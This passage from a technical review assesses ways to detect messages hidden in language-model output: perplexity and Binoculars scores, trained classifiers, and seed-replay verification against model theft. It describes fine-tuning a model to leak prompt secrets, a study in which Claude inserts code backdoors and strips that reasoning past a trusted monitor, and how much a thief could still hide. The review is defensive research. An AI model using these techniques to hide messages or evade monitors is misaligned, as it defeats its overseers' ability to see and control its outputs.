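| More selective training, mathematics (*ADEPT*) | 91.5% | 7.3% | 1.2% | 0.07 |
| Supervised fine-tuning (*The Imitation Game*) | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% | 0.18 |

The last column converts the shares into a score for the case where the trained model always writes its top token and the base model is the reference. Every marginal token then ranks second or lower under the base model, and every shifted token ranks fourth or lower. If the base model always wrote its own top token, its mean log-rank would be zero, so the figures in the last column are the smallest possible model difference.

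For comparison, suppose a code hides one bit in every token by splitting the base model's vocabulary into two random halves and using the bit to decide which half the next token comes from. If the software always picks the highest-ranked token in that half, it writes the top token half the time, the second a quarter of the time, the third an eighth of the time, and so on. The mean log-rank would be about 0.51. Full further training on specialist text can shift the mean log-rank by at least 0.21, which is at least 40% of the shift from this code.

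Reinforcement learning seems to change a model less than supervised fine-tuning does. In *Sparse but Critical*, Haoming Meng, Kexin Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the predictions of models trained with rewards for correct answers to math problems with those of their base model, Qwen2.5-32B, at every position. The predictions were almost unchanged at more than 83% of positions after training with a method called DAPO, and at more than 98% after training with the more cautious SimpleRL. Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model produced larger changes at many more positions.

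The changes were greatest near the beginning of an answer and rose slightly again at the end. A short answer could therefore have a larger difference per token between the two models than a long answer, even if the same one wrote both.

Small changes at most positions don't guarantee a small excess in surprisal, though. *Sparse but Critical* measures change with Jensen–Shannon divergence, a relative of KL divergence that can't exceed one bit at any position, while surprisal has no upper limit. A token with a one-in-a-million probability under the base model has a surprisal of about 20 bits, so if the trained model chose one such token per hundred, the mean surprisal would rise by about 0.2 bits. These tokens should be rare after reinforcement learning, since the training mostly moved probability among tokens that were already plausible.

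### Can ordinary fine-tuning hide a payload?

*Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (Westphal, Navaie and Rosas, 2026) considers an attacker who fine-tunes a model to leak secrets from its prompts. When a prompt contains a four-letter secret, the model converts it into 32 bits and uses each bit to decide which of two halves of the vocabulary the next token of its answer comes from. An organisation that published the model's answers would also publish the secret.

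A defender could use the original model as the reference and look for a rise in perplexity or KL divergence. Westphal and colleagues argue that any fine-tuning causes such a rise, so it isn't evidence of a hidden message. They expect the difference between the two models to be large enough to hide the shift caused by the payload. They recommend looking for traces of the secret in the model's internal activations instead.

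Westphal and colleagues generated text with the fine-tuned models and calculated its perplexity under the base model. They also had the fine-tuned and base models write 32 tokens in response to each of 20 prompts, and used KL divergence to compare their full next-token distributions. Most of the fine-tuned models still wrote coherently. Perplexity and KL divergence rose by more than the other measures of text quality changed, but the researchers judged the increases to be within the range of heavy fine-tuning. For that range, they cite the 2023 paper that introduced direct preference optimization, a method of training models on human preferences.

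The experiment doesn't include a model fine-tuned only on ordinary answers to the same prompts for the same length of time. Such a model would have supplied Q. One training set contained 25% ordinary instruction data, but the other 75% was stegotext, so it isn't a clean baseline. A separate control scrambled the hidden bits so that nobody could recover the secret, but the bits still determined which half of the vocabulary each token came from. The measured increases are therefore the whole excess, and the experiment doesn't show how much of it ordinary fine-tuning would have caused.

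Some of the divergence in the KL figures may also come from differences in context rather than from the training. If each model continued its own answer, the two would soon be predicting from different preceding words.

**The KL bound.** Westphal and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that much larger payloads could escape notice. Suppose the vocabulary has $n$ groups, so that each token carries $\log_2 n$ bits, and the software always writes the model's top token. To send the right bits, fine-tuning must make the likeliest token in the required group the top token overall. Let F be the fine-tuned model's full next-token distribution, before the software picks a token. On average over the groups, they show that

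$$D_{\text{KL}}(F\,\|\,R) \;\ge\; \frac{n-1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{Z}$$

where R is the base model. $Z$ comes from the cheapest way to promote the required token, which is to raise it and lower the tokens above it until they are level. The level is the geometric mean of their original probabilities, and $Z$ is the sum of all the probabilities after this change, before rescaling them to add up to one.

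In Westphal and colleagues' example, the base model gives its top token 50%, the required token 30%, and all other tokens 20%. The top token and the required token both get a weight of √(0.5 × 0.3), or 0.387, so $Z$ is 0.387 + 0.387 + 0.2 = 0.975 and the divergence is about 0.04 bits. They apply this figure to 1,024 groups and conclude that ten bits per token could fit within a divergence much smaller than normal fine-tuning causes.

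The example doesn't work for 1,024 groups because each group has a different best token, and only one of those tokens can have a probability of 30%. One other group contains the top token, so the remaining 1,022 groups share the last 20%. If they share it equally, each best token has a probability of about 0.0002. Promoting one of these tokens means greatly lowering the probabilities of both leading tokens, and the same formula gives a divergence of about 1.77 bits, almost 50 times the figure in the example.

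The surprisal of the resulting text is much higher still. The software writes the promoted token every time, and the base model assigns most of these tokens a surprisal of about 12.3 bits. Clean text made by always taking the base model's top token would have a surprisal of one bit per token, so the payload shift is more than 11 bits per token. Using a different base model wouldn't avoid the problem, because the surprisal lower bound for a payload of this size is an average of ten bits per token. Ordinary fine-tuning seems unlikely to hide such a shift.

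Even in the favourable case, where the required token has a probability of 30% and the top token has 50%, the KL divergence understates the change in surprisal. Fine-tuning only has to move both tokens to about 40%, with the required token slightly higher. This changes the full distribution very little, but always picking the top token now selects the required token every time. The text then contains a token with a surprisal of 1.74 bits where clean text would have had one with 1 bit. Sampling from F would avoid this, but the required token would appear only about 40% of the time and the message would be full of errors.

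A companion result gives a lower bound on perplexity of $2^{(n-1)/n}$, which approaches two as the number of groups grows. This bound concerns how well the fine-tuned model predicts the base model's most likely token. In a reference-model test, and in the perplexity measurements in the same paper, the base model instead scores the fine-tuned model's text. The bound therefore doesn't show that such a test would allow an enormous payload with little increase in perplexity.

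The surprisal lower bound gives a minimum perplexity of $n$ in the direction that matters to the observer. At ten bits per token, $n$ is 1,024.

The argument that fine-tuning could hide a payload is much more convincing at the rate Westphal and colleagues tested, at most one encoded bit per token. A random four-letter secret contains only 18.8 bits, and they spread it over at least 32 tokens, so the lower bound on mean surprisal is at most 0.59 bits per token. If the tokens with probabilities of 50% and 30% are in opposite halves of the vocabulary, encoding raises the mean surprisal from 1 bit to 1.37. Instruction tuning can change a model's entropy by several times that amount.

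## What have the tests found in text known to be altered?

Westphal and colleagues had no ordinary fine-tuned model to compare with theirs, so their figures don't show how much of the rise came from the payload. Other researchers have altered text in a known way and then scored it. How much their results show about payloads depends mainly on what they compared the altered text with.

### Clean and encoded answers from the same models

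Dimgba and Williams made the most useful comparison of clean and altered text. They had two instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, answer prompts on ten topics at lengths of roughly 64 or 256 tokens. They then made versions of the answers with messages hidden in token ranks, synonyms or invisible characters, and succeeded with all three methods for 104 of the clean answers. Two smaller models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-3B, scored the clean and encoded answers.

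Dimgba and Williams's detector is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted measurements to give a single score. They trained it on nine topics, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until every topic had served as the test. Using only the training topics, they set a strict threshold to flag 1% of clean answers and a loose one to get the best F1 score, which balances missed messages against false alarms. The table leaves out the invisible-character messages because a character scan catches them all.

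| Text | AUROC against clean answers | Flagged, strict threshold | Flagged, loose threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 1 of 104 | 35 of 104 |
| Token-rank encoding | 0.986 | 51 of 104 | 104 of 104 |
| Synonym encoding | 0.725 | 1 of 104 | 72 of 104 |

The same two models wrote the clean answers and supplied the text or probabilities for the encoded ones. Any difference between these models and the scoring models therefore affects both groups of answers and can't by itself separate the groups. The AUROC of 0.986 is good evidence that a payload can change likelihood scores enough for a test to detect it.

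The token-rank code was easy to find, though. Each payload bit determines only whether the token's rank must be odd or even, and the encoder takes the highest-ranked token that fits. The code nominally chooses among eight tokens, but except at the very end of the answer, it always uses the model's first or second choice, each about half the time. It does so even where the model is nearly certain of its first choice, such as in the middle of a word. One answer about time management advised students to "avoid pro Crastination" and recommended "calenders" for "schedulING". A spell-checker might also have caught some of these answers, and Dimgba and Williams acknowledge that such wording may have helped the detector.

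The encoding rate of one bit per token may well exceed the per-token entropy of clean answers from tuned models sampling at a temperature of 0.7. If so, no encoding could have carried a message at that rate without changing the distribution.

The detector missed half of the token-rank messages despite its high AUROC, possibly because a few unusual clean answers in the training topics pushed the strict threshold above many of the messages' scores.

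Synonym encoding changed very little of the text because each answer carried only one to four hidden bits. If a substitute word is 5 bits more surprising than the original, it raises the mean surprisal of a 64-token answer by about 0.08 bits and that of a 256-token answer by about 0.02. The detector still did better than guessing. Clean text sampled at a low temperature contains few very improbable words, so a single awkward synonym may have stood out in the measurements that count them.

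Training a separate detector for each code made little difference. The synonym detector reached an AUROC of 0.738 on a slightly larger set, and the token-rank detector reached 0.997. The weak synonym result therefore seems to come from a weak signal rather than from learning several codes at once.

One of their examples isolates the effect of the payload unusually well. Mistral-7B wrote a 66-token answer that called time management "crucial", and the encoder changed that word to "important" to send a single bit. In a later experiment, Dimgba and Williams applied all ten versions of the detector, one per held-out topic, at the loose threshold. All ten flagged the edited answer, but nine had already flagged the clean one. Nine of the ten had also trained on the clean answer, so at least eight flagged an answer that was labeled clean in their own training data. An observer who saw only the edited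 answer would have correctly inferred a hidden message, but mostly from flags that the message did not cause.

### What each kind of measurement contributed

The detector uses 17 measurements in three families. Ten are distributional, five from each of the two scoring models: the mean log-probability, the perplexity, the variance of the log-probabilities, the share of tokens below a cutoff, and the variance between sentences. Five are cross-model comparisons. The other two are semantic and measure whether the answer addresses the prompt and how closely it resembles a paraphrase of itself.

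Using only the distributional measurements, which are ordinary likelihood scores, the detector had an AUROC of 0.891 across all three kinds of hidden message. Adding both the cross-model and semantic measurements raised this only to 0.897.

This is weaker evidence against comparing two reference models than it looks. Three of the five cross-model measurements put both models' scores on the same scale and subtract one from the other. A logistic regression can do that with the distributional measurements by giving one model's score a positive weight and the other's a negative weight. Only the two absolute differences, which ignore which model scored higher, added anything new. The detector also left out the expected surprisal that Binoculars uses as its denominator. A better-designed comparison might contribute more.

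The overall figures also include the invisible-character texts, which the likelihood measurements separated from clean text very well even without the character scan. The three kinds of message have equal numbers of texts, so the overall AUROC is the average of the three individual ones. An overall AUROC of 0.897 implies about 0.98 for the invisible characters. The distributional measurements alone may therefore be considerably weaker on synonyms than 0.891 suggests.

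The main limitation for an outside observer is that Dimgba and Williams tested the detector on new topics but not on new source models. Its training data included clean answers from Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, which they also used to set the scales and cutoffs for its measurements. The detector therefore had rough information about Q for both suspect models. Clean text from a third model could fall anywhere on its scale. Training on one source model and testing on the other would check this directly.

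Dimgba and Williams's result also depends on the code. *Synchronized Logit Steering* (2026) describes an encoder that avoids positions where the model has little choice. Its designers used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, to compare the token ranks in encoded text with those in the same model's greedy output, in which the model always takes its top token. The two distributions were very close. This suggests that Dimgba and Williams's code was clumsy because it encoded at every position, and that other codes that use ranks need not be.

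The designers conclude that their method is robust against rank-based detection, but their test is fairly weak. It pools all the ranks, ignoring where they occurred, and ranks don't show how improbable each token was.

### A colour code scored with Binoculars

Shportko tested the prediction that a payload raises the Binoculars score, which divides a text's surprisal by its expected surprisal. The cover texts were 300 samples of one to six sentences from the science-fiction novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote each sentence to suggest one of eight colours without naming it, which encodes three bits per sentence. To suggest red, for example, it changed "months of effort" to "months of bloodshed and effort". A second model guessed the correct colour 95.7% of the time.

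A model then paraphrased the encoded texts, which reduced the accuracy of the guesses to 54.8%, still above the 12.5% expected by chance. The mean Binoculars score fell from 1.649 to 1.338. A paired t-test gave t = 5.11, so the fall is very unlikely to be due to sampling error.

The effect is still small for anyone trying to classify individual texts. The score fell in 63.3% of the 300 pairs. Dividing t by the square root of 300 gives an average change of about 0.3 standard deviations. If the scores followed bell curves with the reported means and standard deviations, the AUROC would be only about 0.59. This is a rough estimate because the actual scores are far from a bell curve, with one encoded text reaching 14.6. If the paraphrase of that text had an ordinary score, that one pair would account for about a seventh of the average fall.

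The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the payload, because a paraphrase removes part of the payload but also changes the style. Paraphrasing a sentence that never had a payload might lower its score too, because the model would replace the novel's wording with more conventional wording. But Shportko cites earlier work in which adversarial paraphrasing, which rewrites text to fool a detector, raised Binoculars scores. If that happened here, the experiment would understate the payload's effect. Many of the paraphrases also still suggested the right colour, which would be another reason for the experiment to understate the effect.

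Shportko's theorem is about a stegotext and its original, but the experiment doesn't report scores for the originals. Those scores wouldn't isolate the effect of the hidden message either, because the stegotext also replaces a novelist's wording with Claude's. A better control would be to have Claude rewrite every sentence with an added vivid noun that has no assigned meaning. A reference model would give "bloodshed" a low probability in a sentence about a finished project whether or not the word stood for three bits. If the control texts scored as high as the encoded ones, the cause would be the vivid nouns.

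The scores are strangely high. The paraphrases scored almost the same as random sequences of tokens did in the original Binoculars experiments, which averaged about 1.35, and the encoded texts scored higher. The samples may have been too short for a stable ratio, and sentences from the middle of a novel are hard to predict without the preceding pages. The scales may also differ, because Shportko describes the base model as the one that scores the text, whereas the original experiments used the instruction-tuned model.

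Shportko reports a much larger difference, 2.23 standard deviations, from his earlier work on acrostics, which hide a message in initial letters. Constraining initial letters rules out most natural word choices, so a large effect is plausible, but acrostics are also among the easiest codes to spot by eye.

### Missing reasoning is not a hidden message

In a LessWrong post, Ivanova, Wong and colleagues describe a related experiment on whether a smaller, trusted model could tell when a larger model's written reasoning leaves out important steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved interview-style programming problems, either honestly or with instructions to add a backdoor, a hidden flaw that a secret input would trigger. Ivanova and colleagues call the reasoning from the backdoor cases "scheming". QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, then scored the reasoning.

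Mean perplexity was 20% higher for the scheming traces than for the honest ones. A 20% increase in every trace would add 0.26 bits per token. Individual traces varied so much that the two groups overlapped heavily, and the researchers say that one trace's perplexity isn't enough to identify it as scheming.

Claude wrote both groups of traces, so the general difference between Claude and QwQ doesn't explain the gap. But the groups were written under different instructions, and QwQ's context didn't include the request for a backdoor, so it would assign a low probability to reasoning about one. Adding the ordinary programming task to the context made almost no difference, which the researchers hadn't expected. They didn't report a test that also included the backdoor instructions. If the gap disappeared in that test, the missing context would be its cause.

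The scheming traces discussed the backdoor openly, not in code, so anyone who read them could have found it. To imitate a model that leaves scheming out of its written reasoning, Ivanova and colleagues had Claude cut the scheming passages. Perplexity could then separate the edited traces from honest ones little better than chance.

Another method worked much better on the same traces. QwQ read the reasoning up to a given point and predicted the next sentence. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then judged whether this prediction captured the real next step. The share of correct predictions separated the edited traces from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.925.

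That figure may partly reflect the editing. The method also recognised almost all honest traces from which the researchers had removed random passages, so it seems to respond to gaps whatever their cause. A model that left out its scheming itself could write smoothly around the gap. A useful control would be honest traces from which Claude had cut harmless passages with equal care.

Asking another model to look for gaps produced a similar confusion. Qwen3-8B reported missing steps in 13% of complete honest traces and in 31% of honest traces after the researchers removed a fifth of the content. It also reported missing steps in 52% of complete scheming traces, apparently because it misclassified unusual reasoning as discontinuous.

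A commenter on the post distinguished between reasoning that never appears in the text and reasoning that appears there in encoded form, and suggested that the experiment concerned only the former. A skipped step may make a later sentence hard to predict, but a model that hides bits in its choice between "large" and "big" keeps every step and changes only the wording. The sentence-prediction method would miss this code, because a judge who asks whether the next step has the right meaning would accept either word. The method's AUROC of 0.925 and the failure of perplexity on the edited traces therefore don't show how well a test would find an encoded payload.

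### Classifiers trained on stegotext

A likelihood test relies on a payload moving the score in a particular direction. A trained classifier instead learns whatever differences separate labelled stegotexts from clean texts. Yan and colleagues describe a common design, in which a pre-trained language model processes each text and a small classifier sorts the model's internal representations.

Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Next-Generation Steganalysis*, fine-tuned Llama-7B to answer the question of whether a sentence is steganographic. Their stegotexts came from copies of GPT-2 trained on film reviews, news or tweets, and their clean texts were human sentences from the same collections. These are the results for film reviews:

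| Source of sentences | Mean perplexity | Accuracy of the classifier against human text |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 254 | – |
| Arithmetic coding | 262 | 89% |
| Huffman coding | 119 | 91% |
| ADG | 256 | 89% |

Huffman coding gives short codes to likely tokens and long codes to unlikely ones. Its stegotexts were about 1.1 bits per token less surprising than human sentences, so a test for unusually high perplexity would have missed most of them. The classifier could learn to treat low perplexity as a sign of this scheme. It also reached 89% on arithmetic coding and ADG, where average perplexity was almost the same as for human text, so it must have used information that the average doesn't contain.

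That information may be unrelated to hidden messages. Bai and colleagues also trained a general-purpose classifier on film reviews and tweets, using arithmetic coding for the reviews and Huffman coding for the tweets. They then tested it on film reviews generated with Discop, a method absent from the training data. The classifier flagged 761 of 999 Discop texts and 53 of 1,000 human ones, for an accuracy of 85.4%.

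Because Discop preserves its generator's distribution, the classifier would also have flagged about 76% of clean GPT-2 text generated with the same settings. Its success on Discop therefore came entirely from differences between GPT-2's writing and human writing. This fits the paper's explanation that the classifier relies on how fluent and sensible a sentence is, since GPT-2 often writes sentences that are neither.

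The same confusion probably affects comparisons between old and new schemes. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Steganalysis via LLMs*, fine-tuned Llama 2 as a classifier. The classifier was 92% to 99% accurate on VAE-Stega, an older scheme, but only 69% to 84% accurate on LLsM, which uses a large language model. When the training and test sets mixed several LLsM settings, accuracy was about 68%. The newer scheme may hide its payload better, or its generator may just produce text that is more like the clean texts.

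Tang and colleagues came closer to isolating the payload's effect when they tested LLsM at one and two bits per word, with three settings of another parameter. With their faster classifier, doubling the payload raised accuracy from 72% to 82% at one setting and from 69% to 83% at another, but lowered it from 75% to 73% at the third. All the text came from the same generator, so the two large rises suggest that the payload, or the way the scheme makes room for it, contributed to the accuracy. Without clean text from that generator, the comparison can't show how much of the accuracy at one bit per word also came from the payload.

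Success rates often fall sharply when researchers use clean text from the same model. Yan and Murawaki trained classifiers on range-coded text, but these did no better than guessing, and three human judges also struggled to pick out the stegotexts from a mixed set. *HiTMS* (2026), which describes another hiding scheme, reports tests with five pre-trained language models as classifiers, using clean texts from the same prompts and model as the stegotexts. For text from Gemma-3-4b, AUROC was generally around 0.5, and larger classifiers had no consistent advantage.

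If a scheme has no mathematical guarantee like the one for range coding, researchers should also show that the same classifier can find a payload known to be detectable. Dimgba and Williams's detector did catch token-rank messages in answers to the same prompts, so its poor performance on synonyms can't be because it never works.

Detection can be far easier with more access to the suspect model. *Language Models can Learn High-Capacity Secure Steganography* describes a model trained to hide 128-bit secrets at about 1.8 bits per token. A classifier that used features of the text reached an AUROC of only 0.62 against clean text, but one that used the model's full logits reached 1.00. An observer who has only the finished text can't see those logits. The second classifier may also have recognised the altered model rather than a hidden message, since training changes a model's predictions.

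Many hiding schemes fail if the sender's and receiver's computers round numbers differently. One remedy is to run the model with 64-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. Fleshman (2026) found in *STEALTH* that an observer with a copy of the model at each precision can distinguish 64-bit text from 16-bit text. The observer calculates how likely each token is under both copies and adds up the evidence over many messages. The test detects the precision of the arithmetic, so a sender who used 64-bit numbers without hiding anything would produce the same signal.

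Fleshman also describes a likelihood test that looks for too few improbable tokens instead of too many. Some schemes select tokens by dividing up a numerical interval, and limited precision makes them choose the model's rarest tokens less often than they should. An observer with the suspect model's probabilities can look for that shortage in a large collection of text. Because the test compares the text with Q itself, an ordinary difference between the suspect and reference models can't explain a shortage.

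## Can a better baseline separate a payload from model difference?

A likelihood test needs a baseline, the text or distribution that the observer treats as normal. Fleshman's test uses Q, but observers with less access have to choose another baseline. The baseline determines how much of the model difference remains in the result.

### What each baseline removes

Suppose the observer still scores everything with the reference model R, but compares the stegotext with baseline text drawn from a distribution N. The excess then splits as follows:

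$$H(S,R) - H(N,R) = \underbrace{H(S,R) - H(Q,R)}_{\text{payload shift}} + \underbrace{H(Q,R) - H(N,R)}_{\text{leftover model difference}}$$

The payload shift is the same for every baseline. The leftover is zero if baseline text and clean text from the suspect model have the same mean surprisal under R.

In the earlier toy example, R gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, and the suspect model gives them 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The payload raises the mean surprisal under R from 1.45 to 1.73 bits per token. The table adds another trusted model, with probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and a checkpoint of the suspect model, saved before its latest training, that writes A 62% of the time.

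| Baseline text | Mean surprisal under R | Excess of the stegotext | What the observer must assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| R's own | 0.88 bits | 0.84 bits | The suspect model writes like R |
| Another trusted model's | 1.20 bits | 0.52 bits | Both models differ from R in the same way |
| An earlier checkpoint's | 1.39 bits | 0.34 bits | Later training hardly changed the scores |
| Verified clean output of the suspect model | 1.45 bits | 0.28 bits | The text really is clean, and prompts and settings match |

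The payload accounts for 0.28 bits in every row. Text from another trusted model can also be a worse baseline than R's own text. If that model wrote A 92% of the time, the excess would be 1.18 bits, more than with R's text.

An earlier checkpoint usually shares the suspect model's tokenizer and most of its training, so using it as the baseline removes differences from those sources. The scores still reflect everything the model has learned since, and ordinary fine-tuning can change them a lot. But if a recent training run taught the model to hide messages, the earlier checkpoint may be the only version that doesn't hide them.

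Using verified clean output as the baseline removes the whole model difference from the average. An operator worried about a thief can produce this output by running the model on an isolated machine with the same prompts and temperature. But if the model itself is the suspected sender, isolation doesn't make its output clean.

An exact copy of the suspect model can generate clean text for any prompt, on the same condition. It also gives the observer Q at every position. But computing surprisal with the copy instead of R isn't necessarily better. In the toy example, the payload raises mean surprisal by only 0.14 bits under Q, half as much as under R. A copy is more useful for comparing whole distributions or individual random draws.

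### Comparing distributions with a trusted copy

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes two tests of whether a service is running the model it claims to run. Both compare suspect text with output from a trusted copy of the model, though neither was designed to find payloads.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin call their version model equality testing. The observer collects answers to the same prompts from the service and from the copy, then calculates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the two sets. This requires a measure of how similar two texts are, such as the share of positions at which they have the same token. If $k(x,y)$ is that similarity,

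$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(x,x') + \mathbb{E}\,k(y,y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y)$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are two answers from the copy, and $y$ and $y'$ are two from the service. The result is zero if answers from different sources resemble each other as much as answers from the same source do. The test needs only text, so it works on a service that reveals no probabilities.

For one-word answers, the formula reduces to the sum of squared differences between word frequencies. In "The results were", the 65/35 code gives a squared MMD of about 0.028 between clean text and stegotext. For clean text from the suspect model and text from R, it is 0.025. An observer who used R would therefore get almost the same result from clean text as an observer with an exact copy of the suspect model would get from stegotext.

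The rank-based uniformity test (Zhu et al., 2025) needs probabilities from the trusted copy but not from the service. For each prompt, the observer takes one answer from the service and typically 100 from the copy, then uses the copy to score each answer by log-rank. If all 101 answers come from the same distribution, the service's answer is equally likely to take any position when they are sorted by score, with ties broken at random. Over many prompts, the positions of the service's answers should therefore be spread evenly, and clustering at one end shows that the distributions differ.

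Neither test shows what causes a difference. A payload could cause it, but so could a different temperature, altered instructions or quantization (rounding a model's numbers to save memory). The tests can also miss small changes. Karvonen and colleagues report that Zhu and colleagues' test could not reliably distinguish a model rounded to 8 bits from the original. Neither test could detect the 50/50 code with any number of samples, because the code leaves every word's frequency unchanged.

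### Replaying the random draw

Fixed-seed replay uses information that these tests ignore. A server's random choices come from a seed, so a verifier with the seed and an exact copy can work out which token the server should have chosen. Rinberg and colleagues propose the following system:

1. A trusted gateway logs every prompt and answer, with the seed and the versions of the model and software.
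2. An isolated verification server selects logged answers at random.
3. It processes the prompt and answer in one pass through a trusted copy of the model, which gives the probabilities at every position.
4. It regenerates the random numbers from the seed, repeats the draw at each position and compares the result with the logged token.

At every position, the copy works from the tokens the server wrote, so one mismatch doesn't disrupt the rest of the comparison, as it would if the verifier generated a new answer.

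The random selection matters because a thief who knew which answers would be checked could hide payloads in the others. Checking a sample also takes less work than checking every answer. If 1% of answers carry a payload, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

Token-DiFR, the score that Karvonen and colleagues developed for this comparison, applies to software that draws tokens with the Gumbel-Max trick. This method adds a random number to each token's logit and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, which makes each token win exactly as often as its probability requires. If $\ell_i$ is the logit of token $i$, $g_i$ its random number and $T$ the temperature, the score of the logged token $t^*$ is

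$$\delta = \max_i(\ell_i + T g_i) - (\ell_{t^*} + T g_{t^*})$$

The score is zero if the logged token is the one the seed should have produced. Otherwise it measures how far that token fell short of winning. The table shows the calculation for "The results were" at a temperature of 1. The random numbers are made up, and natural log-probabilities replace the logits, which doesn't change the score.

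| Next word | Log-probability | Random number | Total | Score if the word appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | −0.69 | 0.20 | −0.49 | 0.61 |
| mixed | −1.39 | 1.50 | 0.11 | 0 |
| strong | −1.90 | 0.40 | −1.50 | 1.61 |
| poor | −2.30 | −0.30 | −2.60 | 2.72 |

A likelihood test would treat "good" as the least suspicious word because it is the most probable. But with this seed, the server should have written "mixed", so "good" is evidence that something interfered.

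An exact match is too strict a requirement because computers round numbers. The order in which a graphics processor adds numbers can depend on how many other requests it is handling, and a different order gives slightly different logits. If two tokens have nearly equal totals, this can change which one is chosen. Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed and arranged the answers as a tree. About 5% of the points in the tree led to more than one next token. With Llama-3.1-8B on their own machine, the figure was 0.2%.

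The verifier therefore has to measure how large discrepancies normally are in honest runs. In Karvonen and colleagues' honest runs of Llama-3.1-8B, only about one token in 1,000 scored above 0.15, so the 0.61 for "good" would stand out.

For software that lays the probabilities along a line from 0 to 1, the verifier allows for rounding by replacing the random number with a narrow bell curve centred on it. It then calculates how much of the curve lies within the logged token's stretch of the line. Suppose "good" occupies 0 to 0.50, "mixed" comes next, and the curve has a standard deviation of 0.01. If the seed gives 0.495, 69% of the curve lies within "good" and 31% within "mixed", so either word is acceptable. If the seed gives 0.30, only "good" is acceptable, because virtually all of the curve lies within its stretch.

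### Catching a payload that leaves likelihoods unchanged

The random-looking numbers in distribution-preserving encoding give each token its normal probability, but the logged seed would have produced different numbers. In the "The results were" example, a tampered server using the 50/50 code would write the same word as the honest draw only about 35% of the time.

Karvonen and colleagues' wrong-seed experiment is a close substitute for a payload test, which they didn't run. They generated text with the right model and settings but a seed that didn't match the verifier's. The text had the correct distribution but the wrong random draws, as does output from a distribution-preserving encoder whose key is unrelated to the seed. The next table converts their surprisal figures to bits.

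| Run | Llama-3.1-8B: surprisal | Llama-3.1-8B: tokens matching the replay | Qwen3-30B-A3B: surprisal | Qwen3-30B-A3B: tokens matching the replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.72 | 99% | 0.39 | 100% |
| Wrong seed | 0.74 | 76% | 0.39 | 85% |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1 | 0.89 | 97% | 0.42 | 99% |
| Model rounded to 4 bits | 0.81 | 92% | 0.43 | 93% |
| Normal, with different software | 0.74 | 99% | 0.39 | 95% |

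The wrong seed barely changed the surprisal, but nearly a quarter of Llama's tokens no longer matched. Most of the rest matched because one candidate token had almost all the probability. On Qwen, Token-DiFR separated wrong-seed text from normal text with an AUROC of 0.9999 when it averaged over 100 tokens. It would quickly catch a thief who encoded data throughout every answer.

A more patient thief could alter only a few tokens. In another experiment, Karvonen and colleagues simulated a similar case, a bug that ignored the probabilities for 1% of tokens and picked at random between the two most likely candidates. A code that used this choice to hide one bit in every hundredth token would leave the same trace. Token-DiFR detected the bug on Llama with modest batch sizes, but its average score failed to detect it on Qwen. When they counted only the most extreme scores, detection on Qwen was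 perfect with 10,000 tokens, enough for the thief to send about 100 bits.

Replay is also less vulnerable than surprisal to a sender who adjusts the temperature. If a code raises the mean surprisal, the sender can lower the temperature until the average looks normal again. Karvonen and colleagues tested this adjustment on rounded models instead of payloads. Surprisal-based detection fell almost to chance, while Token-DiFR still worked. Their comparison may be slightly unfair to surprisal, because they counted only high scores as suspicious and the adjusted 4-bit Llama scored a little below normal, at 0.66 bits against 0.72. A test that also flagged unusually low scores might have done better.

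### How much could a thief still hide?

The thief can still hide data, but only at positions where rounding makes more than one token acceptable. Rinberg and colleagues calculated an upper limit on this data but didn't build an encoder to hide it. They counted the tokens that the verifier would accept at each position. If it would accept four, the choice among them can carry at most two bits.

They also use each token's rank. They label a token "suspicious" if it fails the seed check but is among the model's top eight, and assume it could carry three bits. They label a token "dangerous" if it fails both checks, and assume it could carry as much as a free choice from the whole vocabulary. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, on 500 chat prompts with answers of up to 500 tokens, the resulting limit on what a thief could hide was less than 0.5% of the information the thief could otherwise send.

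This is the basis for their estimate that verification would slow a theft at least 200-fold. The 100% baseline appears to be a free choice from the whole vocabulary, which would carry about 16 bits per token but produce gibberish. A 200-fold reduction from that baseline gives a limit of about 0.08 bits per token. A thief who hid data in natural-looking text would already be restricted to that text's entropy, which was about 0.39 bits per token for the same model in Karvonen and colleagues' experiments. Verification is guaranteed to slow that thief only about fivefold on ordinary chat prompts. The real slowdown could be much greater, since the limit assumes that the thief exploits every acceptable token perfectly.

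The false-positive rate is unclear. The paper's abstract gives it as below 10⁻², or 1%, but its list of contributions gives 10⁻²%, which is a hundred times smaller. The rate applies to individual tokens, so if errors are independent, a rate of 1% would put at least one false flag in 99% of honest 500-token answers, while a rate of 0.01% would do so in only 5%. A caption also expresses the rate as a percentage, which favours the smaller figure but doesn't settle the matter. Both figures cover only "dangerous" tokens. Up to 0.5% of tokens could be "suspicious" as well, or two or three in each 500-token answer.

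The paper's most general theorem can't answer this question because its upper bound on the false-positive rate exceeds 100% for any threshold strict enough to restrict the thief. The true rate has to be measured.

Rinberg and colleagues expect tighter limits if the thief's outside accomplice doesn't know the seed. In their runs, about 2% of positions had more than one acceptable token, usually two. With one bit at each of these positions, the payload would be about 0.02 bits per token. They also give a formula for a stricter system, in which the server must commit to each token before it receives the random number for the next. With the same inputs, the formula gives 0.86 bits per token, a weaker limit even though the system is stricter. In the formula, a forced token appears to be almost always the opposite of the one the thief wanted, which an accomplice could reverse. If forced tokens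 are random instead, the result is about 0.0003 bits per token. This supports the claim that the stricter system is safer, but not the printed formula.

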